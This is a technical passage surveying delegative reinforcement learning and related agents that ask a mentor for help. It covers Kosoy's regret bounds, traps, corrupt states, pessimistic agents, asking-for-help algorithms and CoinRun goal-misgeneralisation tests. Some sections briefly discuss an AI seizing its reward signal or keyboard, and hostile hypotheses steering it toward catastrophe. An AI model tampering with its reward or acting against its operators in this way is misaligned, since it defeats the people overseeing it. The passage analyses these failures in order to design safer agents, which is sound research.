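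Sanity is stricter than β-rationality about fatal errors, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action, while a β-rational one may do so with a tiny probability. An operator who accidentally presses a fatal button once in a million rounds is therefore not sane for any ε. The 2019 algorithm treats every action the advisor might take as safe, so if its hypotheses allowed for such slips on every button, the agent would consider every button safe, including the fatal ones.

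An agent that always delegates to a sane advisor can fail badly. In a multi-armed bandit, which is like a row of slot machines, actions have no lasting consequences. Every action is therefore safe, so even an advisor who chooses at random is ε-sane, provided ε is below one divided by the number of actions. Suppose there are three machines, one of which gives a reward of 1 in every round while the others give nothing. A random advisor gets a third of the attainable reward, so an agent that always delegated would have a regret of 2/3 at every horizon.

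Copying the advisor's most frequent action, which worked in DIRL, doesn't help either. If the advisor plays the good machine 15% of the time and one of the bad ones 85% of the time, an agent that copies its most frequent action gets no reward. A DRL agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and use the rewards to find out which of those are good.

### Sampling a plan and checking each step

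The agent has N hypotheses. Each one specifies how actions change the state and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state, and the advisor is ε-sane under all of them. For every hypothesis, Kosoy fixes an optimal policy that uses only actions the advisor takes with a probability above ε. The agent starts with equal probabilities and then follows these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, using the current probabilities, and adopt its optimal policy for the next T rounds.
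2. In each round, check the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's choice.
4. Drop every hypothesis whose probability is below η, and rescale the others.
5. If the drawn hypothesis drops out early, spend the rest of the T rounds on actions that pass the check in step 2, and delegate when there are none. Then go back to step 1.

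Without the check, this is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. The check works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. If the agent hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe. The agent can therefore experiment freely with these actions, whereas an agent using the rule from Lemma A never experiments on its own.

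The example with a fatal, a useless and a good button shows how much seeing the reward helps the agent. The horizon is a million rounds, with T = 32 and η = 0.03. The advisor presses the good button one time in eight and the useless one otherwise. Suppose red is good, green is useless and blue is fatal, but the agent draws the hypothesis that blue is good and red is useless. Blue is fatal under two of the six hypotheses, so the agent delegates.

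The advisor probably presses green. The agent sees that green yields no reward and does no harm, which leaves two hypotheses. Either red is good and blue is fatal, or the reverse. The hypothesis the agent drew is now ruled out, so the agent presses green, the only button that passes the check, for the rest of the 32 rounds. It then draws one of the two remaining hypotheses. The button that is good under that hypothesis is fatal under the other, so the agent delegates until the advisor presses red.

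The DRL agent delegates eight times on average. Including the rounds it spends on green by itself, it loses at most about 70 rounds' worth of reward on average, or 0.007% of the total. It loses so little because it needs to see the good button pressed only once. At the same horizon, an agent using Lemma A's rule lost about 31% because it had to work out which button was good from an advisor who pressed it in 50.8% of rounds.

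### Four ways to lose reward

In Theorem 1, Kosoy proves that the regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant C times

ηN + D/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N / η² · (1/ε + |A|).

As before, |A| is the number of actions. D measures how sensitive the best attainable value is to the discount factor in the most sensitive state, averaged over the hypotheses. It is roughly the number of rounds of reward that the agent can lose through a non-fatal error.

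The term ηN covers the possibility that the agent drops the true hypothesis. As in Lemma A, Kosoy derives it by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that learns the truth at that moment.

D/T is the loss from changing plans. After each interval of T rounds, the agent may adopt a new policy and be in a poor position to follow it. It has taken only safe actions, so on average it has lost no long-run value, and a poor position loses it at most about D rounds' worth of reward, which is a share (1 − γ)D of the total. About 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, so the losses add up to about D/T. With D = 10, this is 0.31 for T = 32 and 0.01 for T = 1,000.

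The square root comes from following the wrong hypothesis. Suppose not knowing the true hypothesis makes the agent lose, on average, a share δ of an interval's reward. The rewards in that interval must then depend on which hypothesis is true, and Kosoy shows that seeing them yields at least 2ηδ² nats of information. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, it can't keep losing much. If the loss is spread evenly over the intervals that matter, δ is at most √((1 − γ)T ln N / (2η)). A DIRL agent can't learn this way because it doesn't see its rewards.

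The last term limits the loss from delegating. When the agent delegates instead of taking the action it had planned, the advisor would take that action with a probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis and would never take it under some other one. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η. Kosoy proves that the advisor's choice then yields at least

η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)) nats,

which is about 0.038η for ε = 0.1. The same minimum applies when the drawn hypothesis has dropped out and no action passes the check.

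The minimum is proportional to η, whereas in DIRL the corresponding figure is proportional to the square of a small probability. Here a single choice by the advisor can rule out a hypothesis, but a DIRL agent may have to detect a slight difference in how often the advisor takes an action. With six hypotheses, the imaginary agent delegates at most 47/η times on average. For η = (1 − γ)^(1/4), this limit is about 1,500 at a horizon of a million and 47,000 at a horizon of a trillion, compared with 3.2 million and 32 billion for DIRL.

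Kosoy's proof treats all the reward in an interval as lost if the agent delegates even once, which gives each delegation a weight of up to (1 − γ)T. The proof also depends on the number of delegations in intervals where the agent has drawn the true hypothesis. The agent draws it with probability at least η, so looking only at these intervals can raise the expected number by a factor of at most 1/η, which is why η appears squared.

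If T is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) and η is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), all four terms go to 0 at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4). The agent's normalised regret is therefore of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), or about t^(3/4) rounds' worth of reward at horizon t, and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If T and 1/η instead grew like the cube root of the horizon, the first two terms would shrink faster, but the last would not shrink.

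The 2017 version extends the result from finite to countable lists of hypotheses, without a common rate. By Proposition 1, the extended result also covers Bayes-optimal agents with a suitable prior.

### How long the horizon has to be

Corollary 1 in Kosoy's paper limits the regret under each hypothesis, and not only the average. For a long enough horizon, the regret is at most CΞ(1 − γ)^(1/4), where

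Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (D + 1)]^(1/4).

With six hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and D = 10, Ξ is about 59. The paper doesn't specify C. If C were 1, the bound would be below 1, and therefore informative, only when 1 − γ is below about 8 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a horizon of more than 12 million rounds. Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 takes a horizon 10,000 times as long, so guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would take a horizon of about 120 billion rounds.

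The factor N⁶ makes the bound very sensitive to the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses instead of six, the horizon would have to exceed 600 trillion rounds for the bound to be informative. Much of this length comes from requiring a guarantee under every hypothesis. If a guarantee on average over the six hypotheses is enough, the bound is informative above about 9,000 rounds, again with C = 1.

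The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy attributed this to the agent's ability to generalise from one state to another.

Corollary 1 also bounds how often the agent delegates to its advisor. With the same numbers and a horizon of a trillion rounds, the probability that it delegates more than 10 million times (one round in 100,000) is at most about 7.5%.

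### Whether the agent must be able to go back

Michael Cohen objected that Kosoy's 2017 result seemed to apply only to ergodic processes, where the agent can always go back. If so, the theorem would not cover traps. He had found a line in one of the proofs that assumes, without loss of generality, that the agent can reach every state from the starting state.

But the agent need not be able to leave every state it can reach. In Kosoy's two-state example, action b leads from the starting state to a trap. The agent can reach both states from the start but can't return from the trap, so the process isn't ergodic. The theorem still covers this case. A sane advisor takes only action a in that world and only b in the world where the actions are swapped, so the agent learns which world it is in from a single delegation.

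Cohen also pointed out that discarding the unreachable states might leave only the starting state, if no action ever takes the agent out of it. Discarding the others is then harmless, because the agent could never have visited them.

In a second comment, Cohen questioned Kosoy's statement that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. The statement was too strong, since many of these bounds instead assume a world without traps. The 2019 paper mentions both kinds of bound.

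### Staying out of corrupt states

In some states, both the reward signal and the advisor may be unreliable. For these cases, Kosoy requires an advisor who is locally sane. In every uncorrupted state, the advisor takes only safe actions, never risks entering a corrupt state, and takes a nearly optimal action with probability above ε. In a corrupt state, the advisor may do anything. At least one nearly optimal action must also be certain to avoid corruption, so that the agent doesn't have to choose between good results and reliable information.

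Two hypotheses may disagree about which states are corrupt, but they must agree on the reward after any history that is uncorrupted under both. Suppose an agent could enter a room where its sensor would show the maximum reward. The reading is genuine under one hypothesis, but the room is corrupt under the other. An advisor would never enter a corrupt room, so the agent delegates the decision to the advisor instead of trusting the sensor.

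The proof assigns corrupt states a permanent reward of 0. Avoiding them loses at most a fraction of order 1 − γ of the value, so the regret is still of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that the protection from traps also covers changes the agent might make to itself.

Kosoy considered even local sanity unrealistic for people, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

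### When small errors add up

Sanity is not enough in arbitrary environments. In November 2017, Kosoy described two worlds with three actions: a, b and "commit". Neither world gives any reward before the agent commits. If the agent commits at round τ, rewards arrive between rounds τ and 2τ and then stop permanently. The frequency of these rewards equals the share of a among the agent's earlier actions in the first world, and the share of b in the second.

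The best policy in the first world is to play a for about 0.69t rounds and then commit, which gives a utility of 0.25. Playing b once instead of a lowers the share of a by 1/τ for τ rounds, so it loses about one round's reward. So an advisor who tosses a coin to choose between a and b until committing makes only small errors and takes the optimal action half the time. This advisor satisfies the natural extension of sanity to general environments.

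This advisor tosses the same coin in both worlds, and the agent gets no other clue before it commits. No action after that makes any difference. If the agent commits without knowing which world it is in, playing a and b equally often gets it about 0.125 in each, and any other division gets it less in one of them. Its regret doesn't go to 0 as the horizon grows.

This case can't occur in a finite MDP, because the state would have to record how often the agent had played a and b, and the number of possible counts grows without limit. With a fixed list of states, a non-fatal error loses the agent at most a fixed number of rounds. DIRL's condition rules out the advisor rather than the environment, because a β-rational advisor can't choose between a better and a worse action by tossing a fair coin.

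Kosoy believed DRL would extend to finite MDPs in which the agent sees only part of the state, and to some infinite ones. A stricter condition on the advisor could rule out small losses far in the future, but Kosoy suspected it would be too strict.

### Dangers that the advisor cannot remove

Another result of November 2017 deals with worlds where doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose somebody may launch a hostile AI that destroys everything, with probability δ in each round until someone prevents it. With δ = 0.001, every wasted round loses 0.1% of all future value, whatever the horizon. A sane advisor can't waste a single round, so it must already know the best way to remove the danger. But people would want an agent's help precisely when they don't know this.

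Kosoy therefore divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In a safe state, the advisor must still be sane. In a dangerous state, both the world and the advisor may go wrong with a probability of up to δ per round. Apart from that, the advisor must not destroy long-run value, and it must take the best step towards safety with a probability above ε.

Let τ now be the expected number of rounds the best policy needs to reach safety. If τ is much shorter than the horizon t, and catastrophes would strike many times per horizon, the agent's regret is of order δ · τ^(1/4) · t^(3/4). The ordinary DRL bound allows the agent to waste about τ^(1/4) · t^(3/4) rounds, and the agent loses a share δ of the future for each round it spends in danger.

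For example, suppose the horizon is a trillion rounds, τ = 100 and δ = 10⁻¹¹. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.03. If nobody removed the danger, the probability of surviving the whole horizon would be below 0.005%.

Kosoy illustrates this with a secret code of n binary digits. Entering the right code ends the danger, and confirming a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The advisor types and deletes digits at random. When the right code appears, the advisor recognises it and confirms it with probability ε. It almost never confirms a wrong one. With 100 digits there are about 10³⁰ codes, and if δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the catastrophe will almost certainly happen before the advisor finds the right one.

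The agent starts with a fixed number of candidate codes. It can type one of them and delegate the decision to confirm it, so it needs the advisor to judge codes but not to search for them. In a series of problems where the horizon grows like n⁶ and δ shrinks like n⁻⁵, the agent's probability of catastrophe goes to 0 as the code gets longer, though only like n^(−1/4). Kosoy compares this to a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for agents that act on their overseer's approval, with the code as the plan that the advisor approves.

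MIRI notes that standard DRL can't deal with dangers that the advisor can't remove. The extension still needs an advisor who is sane once the danger is over. Kosoy thought this fairly realistic, because the agent only needs to be able to bring about some situation that the advisor can manage. The agent might even build other machines to do its work and then destroy itself, after which the advisor could do no harm through the agent.

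### Accidents and intentions

Rohin Shah covered the 2019 paper in the newsletter *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* and wondered whether the focus on traps was necessary. Shah thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and was much more worried about a system that works against people on purpose.

Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes also result from ignorance. An agent that deliberately takes control of its own reward signal does so only because it doesn't know that this makes the signal worthless. An agent misled by a hostile hypothesis in its prior is ignorant in the same way. If a disastrous action looks best under such a hypothesis, the true hypothesis still implies that the advisor would never take it, so a DRL agent delegates. The advisor's choice is then evidence against the hostile hypothesis.

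Passing the check in step 2 takes more than a majority of the probability, so even a hostile hypothesis with a probability of 90% can't make the agent take a fatal action while the true hypothesis remains. But if the probability of the true hypothesis falls below η, the agent drops it and loses this protection. Kosoy also made an exception for hostile processes inside the agent's computer that could affect the world other than through the agent's actions.

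Shah was still not convinced that a suitable prior would be easy to find, and expected it to contain many more hypotheses that lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy saw little extra difficulty, because any AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe needs detailed models of people anyway, including the advisor.

### DIRL and DRL side by side

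The table leaves out constant factors. The rates for *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assume that β = t, as with the softmax advisor described earlier. With a less careful advisor, DIRL's regret bound is worse. Both sets of rates assume a finite list of hypotheses and an advisor who is always reliable.

| | DIRL | DRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Observations, and the advisor's action after a delegation | The same, and its reward |
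| Environments | Any, including those that depend on the whole history | Finite Markov decision processes |
| The advisor's favourite action | Must be optimal | May be any safe action |
| The optimal action | Must be the likeliest, possibly tied with others | Needs a probability above ε |
| Fatal actions by the advisor | Allowed with a probability that falls exponentially in β | Never allowed |
| Normalised regret | t^(−1/3) | t^(−1/4) |
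| Number of delegations | t^(2/3) | t^(1/4) |
| Both rates at a horizon of a trillion | Regret 0.0001, 100 million delegations | Regret 0.001, 1,000 delegations |

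## Other agents that ask a mentor for help

In Kosoy's frameworks, each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor, so the advisor's choices are evidence about what is dangerous. Other researchers have designed agents that don't need this link between the advisor and the world. These agents can still ask their advisor, called a mentor, to act for them. Some are cautious because they plan for bad outcomes they can't rule out, and others because they check how far a situation is from those they have already asked about.

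### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a Bayesian agent that sees its reward and has a fixed discount factor. As in DIRL, the environment may depend on the whole history. The agent has two separate priors, one over world models and one over models of the mentor's policy, and the truth must be in both. A number β between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with β-rationality, sets how pessimistic the agent is. In each round, the agent follows these steps:

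1. Rank the world models by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until they have more than a share β of the total.
2. Find the lowest value that each policy has in any of these models. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest, and call this value Y.
3. Draw one world model and one mentor model at random from the posteriors. Let X be the value of following that mentor in that world.
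4. Draw a random positive number Z, for example evenly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, defer to the mentor. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.
5. Update the world models on the new observation and reward. If the mentor acted, update the mentor models too.

Suppose three world models have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.07, and many others share the rest. With β = 0.95, the agent plans for the worst of these three. If Y is 0.5 and the mentor would get 0.8 according to the random draw, the agent defers when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent sometimes asks even when the mentor's advantage is slight. But Z is always positive, so the agent asks less and less once that advantage has gone.

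The rule about Y = 0 applies when every policy earns nothing in at least one of the models the agent has kept. Cohen and Hutter prove that this case occurs only finitely many times, assuming that real rewards always exceed some positive minimum.

They also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to 0. Neither result gives a rate. Both values are measured from the agent's current situation, even if it is already in a trap, so showing that the agent avoids traps requires a separate theorem.

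### Why the agent respects precedent

That theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event can be anything a program could recognise from the history and the next action, within certain limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter show that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but they have to trust the mentor not to cause it.

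The proof uses the same device as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but to establish safety. For any event E, the agent's class of models is broad enough to include one that matches the true model until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. Call this ratio c, and let w be the prior probability of the true model.

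If the gloomy model has a posterior probability above 1 − β, it must be among the models that the agent keeps. Any plan that makes E happen now then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers a plan with a positive worst-case value and, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

The gloomy model could only drop out if the true model became too improbable. By a standard result called Doob's inequality, the probability that the true model ever falls to 1/k of its starting probability is at most 1/k. The agent's risk of causing E is therefore at most

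(1 − β) / (cw).

Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the pessimistic model is a thousandth as probable. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.99, the bound on the risk is 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. If it reached 50%, β could be 0.999995. The ratio c is different for every event, and more complicated events usually need more pessimism.

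The theorem covers only events that have not yet happened. Once the mentor has driven through a flooded street, driving through flooded streets in general is no longer unprecedented, though driving through water deeper than any the mentor has entered still is. A corollary applies the theorem to actions that the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to 0, provided a program can recognise these actions within the same limits.

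This doesn't make the agent a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin each round, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will therefore eventually become 99% sure that they don't come from the fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure.

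The observer becoming 99% sure is an unprecedented event, which a very pessimistic agent should almost never cause. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually makes the toss that convinces the observer. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99%, and an ordinary toss by the mentor provides the remaining evidence. This is harmless here, but it shows that the mentor must be trustworthy even in situations the agent has created. Kosoy had the same worry about an advisor who takes over halfway through a plan.

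### Whether pessimism cures paranoia

Without a mentor, pessimism makes paranoia much worse. In the earlier example, where a familiar action is worth 0.5 and a new one either gives 1 or leads to a trap, an ordinary Bayesian agent tries the new action if the probability of a trap is below 50%. The pessimistic agent tries it only if that probability is below 5% when β = 0.95, or below one in ten million when β = 0.9999999.

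The mentor can change this by example. Suppose the agent thinks the new action is a trap with probability 60%, but the action is good, and the agent knows that the mentor takes it one time in ten. In the good world, the mentor's policy is worth 0.55. The agent draws the good world 40% of the time, and Z is then small enough with probability 2.5%, so the agent defers to the mentor in about 1% of rounds. After about a thousand rounds, the mentor will have taken the new action. The agent sees that it is good and takes it in every later round, earning a reward of 1 per round, compared with the mentor's 0.55.

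If the mentor never takes the new action, the pessimistic agent never will either, even if the action is good. It then gets 0.5 per round forever, as much as the mentor, and so meets the guarantee. Kosoy's theorems exclude this case by requiring an advisor who takes the best action at least sometimes.

The two agents draw different conclusions when an advisor avoids an action. If Kosoy's advisor keeps avoiding an action that it would often take if the action were safe, the agent concludes that the action is probably a trap. Cohen and Hutter's agent has separate priors for the world and the mentor, so it learns only that this mentor avoids the action.

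Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would still outperform a human mentor. A 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and people often miss such patterns. The safety bound may require far more than 99%, as the example above shows. Evidence can quickly provide that much confidence, since a rival explanation that predicts each observation half as well falls below one in ten million after 24 observations. But such observations never reduce the probability of a model that predicts ruin only after some new event, so the agent can use patterns freely only where they don't lead to anything new.

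Pessimism may also discourage the agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the reward is whatever number somebody types at a keyboard in one model, and how satisfied the operators are in another. Both models fit the evidence until the agent seizes the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize it to test which model is right. A pessimistic agent plans for the worse of the two models, so it would expect seizing the keyboard to lead to dissatisfied operators and a low reward. Cohen and Hutter consider this argument too loose to rely on.

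Their agent also requires far too much computation unless its class of models is very simple.

### Putting a large loss into the prior

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect without searching for the worst model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds where rewards can be as low as −L. After a long run of normal rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it stays on familiar ground. A new scheme can add little to those rewards and might lead to −L.

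Suppose the trap in the example with the familiar action gives −100 per round instead of 0. The agent maximises its expected reward, so it now tries the new action only if the probability of a trap is below about 0.5%.

The agent lets a mentor act for one round whenever its best expected value falls to −1 or lower. It also hands over control at random, with probability m^(−1/3) in round m, for ln m / (6(1 − γ)) rounds. With γ = 0.99, these random handovers last about 230 rounds by the millionth round, and the mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. By the trillionth round, the mentor's share of the time has fallen to about 4%.

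Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can have several mentors. In all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, ignoring constant factors, it does at least about as well as the best of them would from the same position. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such rate. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that their agent's own optimising never triggers a simple event before a mentor has triggered it. Their safety bound does not get worse as the true environment becomes more complex, whereas Cohen and Hutter's does. But the new agent's performance is still judged only from the position it has reached, even if its earlier actions made that position worse.

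### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A second line of work uses neither a posterior nor observed rewards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts with an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T rounds.

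Multiplying the chances of safety in each round makes the goal much stricter than a low average error. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own, which must go to 0 as T grows. The agent never sees these probabilities, because people in the real world see only whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns only from what the mentor does.

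In the real world, the same situation almost never occurs twice, so the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues make this possible with an assumption they call local generalisation. They describe each situation by n numbers, so that any two situations have a distance between them. If the agent is in situation x and takes the mentor's action for an earlier situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, the change is at most 0.001.

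Whether this holds depends on how the situation is described in numbers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place them far apart. The agent needs a reliable way to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L or the description.

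### When a limited number of questions is not enough

Local generalisation alone does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help goes to 0, there are cases where its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The line from 0 to 1 consists of many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe, and the other is slightly risky in the middle and harmless at the edges, so the risk never changes abruptly. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next.

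With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action has an average risk of only 0.0025%. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of surviving all of them is about 0.001%.

There must be far more sections than questions, but far fewer than rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

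The mentor's policy in this example is too irregular to learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. When there are two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which every combination of choices matches some policy in the class. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" has VC dimension 1, since no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The situations must also come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an adversary can pick the exact situations, the class must meet a stricter condition.

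### From prediction to safety to reward

Under these assumptions, a fairly simple agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. In 2024, Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether such an agent could also collect a high reward in an MDP where it never gets a second attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, even with infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues prove this with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

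A learner that predicts the mentor's action in every round, and always hears the right answer, makes only about d log T mistakes over T rounds, where d is the VC dimension. If it instead asks in about k of the T rounds, chosen at random, and learns only from those, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the number a full-feedback learner would make in k rounds.

The agent follows this learner by default, but adds a check to limit the harm from the learner's few mistakes. Before taking a proposed action, it finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took that action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor. Each remaining mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.

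**From safety to reward.** Any agent that avoids catastrophe in the sense above, whatever the risks are, also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor, so this step requires no change to the agent.

For example, suppose one number describes each state, L and d are both 1, and we ignore constant factors. Over a million rounds, the agent asks at random about 32,000 times and uses ε = 0.001. It makes about 330 mistakes, and each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total risk is at most about 0.33. Over a trillion rounds, it makes about 21,000 mistakes, but ε falls to one millionth, so the total risk is at most about 0.02.

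The third reduction splits the agent's regret into two parts. Action-based regret compares the reward of each of the agent's actions with the reward of the mentor's action in the same state. State-based regret compares the reward the mentor would earn by acting in the agent's state with the reward the mentor would earn by acting in the state it would have reached alone. An agent that enters Hell in the first round of the "Heaven or Hell" problem has no action-based regret after that, because all actions in Hell are equally bad. But its state-based regret is T − 1, nearly the maximum.

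Plaut and colleagues limit state-based regret by using the fact that the agent never sees payoffs. Its behavior therefore doesn't depend on them, and the bound from the second reduction holds for all payoffs at once. This lets them choose payoffs that track how likely the agent is to drift away from the states the mentor would visit. If that likelihood is at most δ in every round, the agent loses at most δT by being in worse states. This is why the total risk, not just the average, must go to 0. In the example above, the loss is at most about a third of the maximum reward over a million rounds, and about 2% over a trillion.

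The result gets much weaker as the number of dimensions n grows. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent needs about 10 questions to have one within 0.1 of every point on a line of length 1, but about 10 billion to do the same in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Questions and regret grow like | Share of rounds with a question, T = 10¹² | Rounds until this share is 10% |
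|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 0.1% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 28% | 10²² |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 87% | 10²⁰² |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem is uninformative for a robot that treats every pixel as a separate dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the agent could start from a set of recorded examples, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

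### Matching the mentor or surpassing it

Plaut and colleagues compare this agent only with its mentor, so if the mentor wastes half of the attainable reward, an agent that does the same has no regret. A DIRL agent can do much better than its advisor because it infers the reward, as in the example with three buttons. A DRL agent can also improve on its advisor, because it sees its reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent sees its reward too and sometimes surpasses its mentor, but their theorem guarantees only that it catches up.

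DIRL has a stronger guarantee than Plaut and colleagues' method because it assumes that the advisor's favourite action is the best one. If a habit outweighs the advisor's preference, a DIRL agent can do far worse than the advisor alone. Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the mentor is good at anything, so their agent copies such mistakes but doesn't amplify them. However, their mentor must always take the same action in the same state, whereas Kosoy's advisor is noisy.

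To infer a goal, the agent also needs a person whose actions can express it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games like CIRL. It constructs cases where the person has fewer actions than possible preferences and an adversary keeps changing the person's true preference. With two actions, any learner's regret can be at least T/6.

Plaut and colleagues also object that Kosoy's 2019 algorithm works only with finitely many states, so a patient enough agent could ask about them all. They add that its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but Kosoy's formula doesn't contain that number.

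### Trial runs and safe defaults

A mentor can also help by showing the agent what its plans would lead to. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent can specify a policy and ask for a trial run of it. For a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm has a form of regret of order √T over T rounds and needs about log T steps of trial runs. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of about 1,000 and take about 14 steps of trial runs. In simple grid worlds, the algorithm did better than two standard learning algorithms.

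Both figures depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case, regret and the number of trial runs both grow in proportion to T. The trial runs also have to be carried out without suffering their consequences. A good simulator makes this possible, but Kosoy developed delegation for tasks where no simulator is good enough.

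*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor, since one may not always be available. The agent can always do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. That policy never earns more than 1 per round, but its losses have no limit. The policy's reward changes by at most L times the distance between situations. If it earns 0.5 in the most familiar situation and L is 1, it earns at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.3 from that situation, but it could lose 1.5 at a distance of 2.

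Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can learn safely whether to act, and any agent's regret may grow in proportion to T. Their agent explores only near familiar situations, and how far it goes depends on how large a loss is acceptable over its lifetime. Its average regret goes to 0 if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, but as with a mentor, this takes exponentially longer in higher dimensions.

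### Tests in simulated worlds

All the agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations need to recognise those situations, and experiments suggest that this is hard. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the video game CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent had learned to run to the right, and often jumped over the coin. It could ask for help from a second agent that had trained on the new levels.

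Trinh and colleagues compared several rules for when to ask, using 1,000 levels per experiment. Five rules made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than no help, but clearly worse than asking at random equally often. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Two other rules used a program that detects unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network. They did better than the first five, but only about as well as asking at random.

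To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two more rules on the new levels, which a real agent could not do. One used the game's images and triggered requests for help in 11.4% of rounds when the coin was in view, and never when it wasn't. The other used only the first agent's internal representation of the game. It triggered requests less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without (13.4%), and seemed to trigger them near ledges instead. Both rules did much better than every other method. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the first agent's network didn't represent the coin at all, since the coin's position had never mattered in training.

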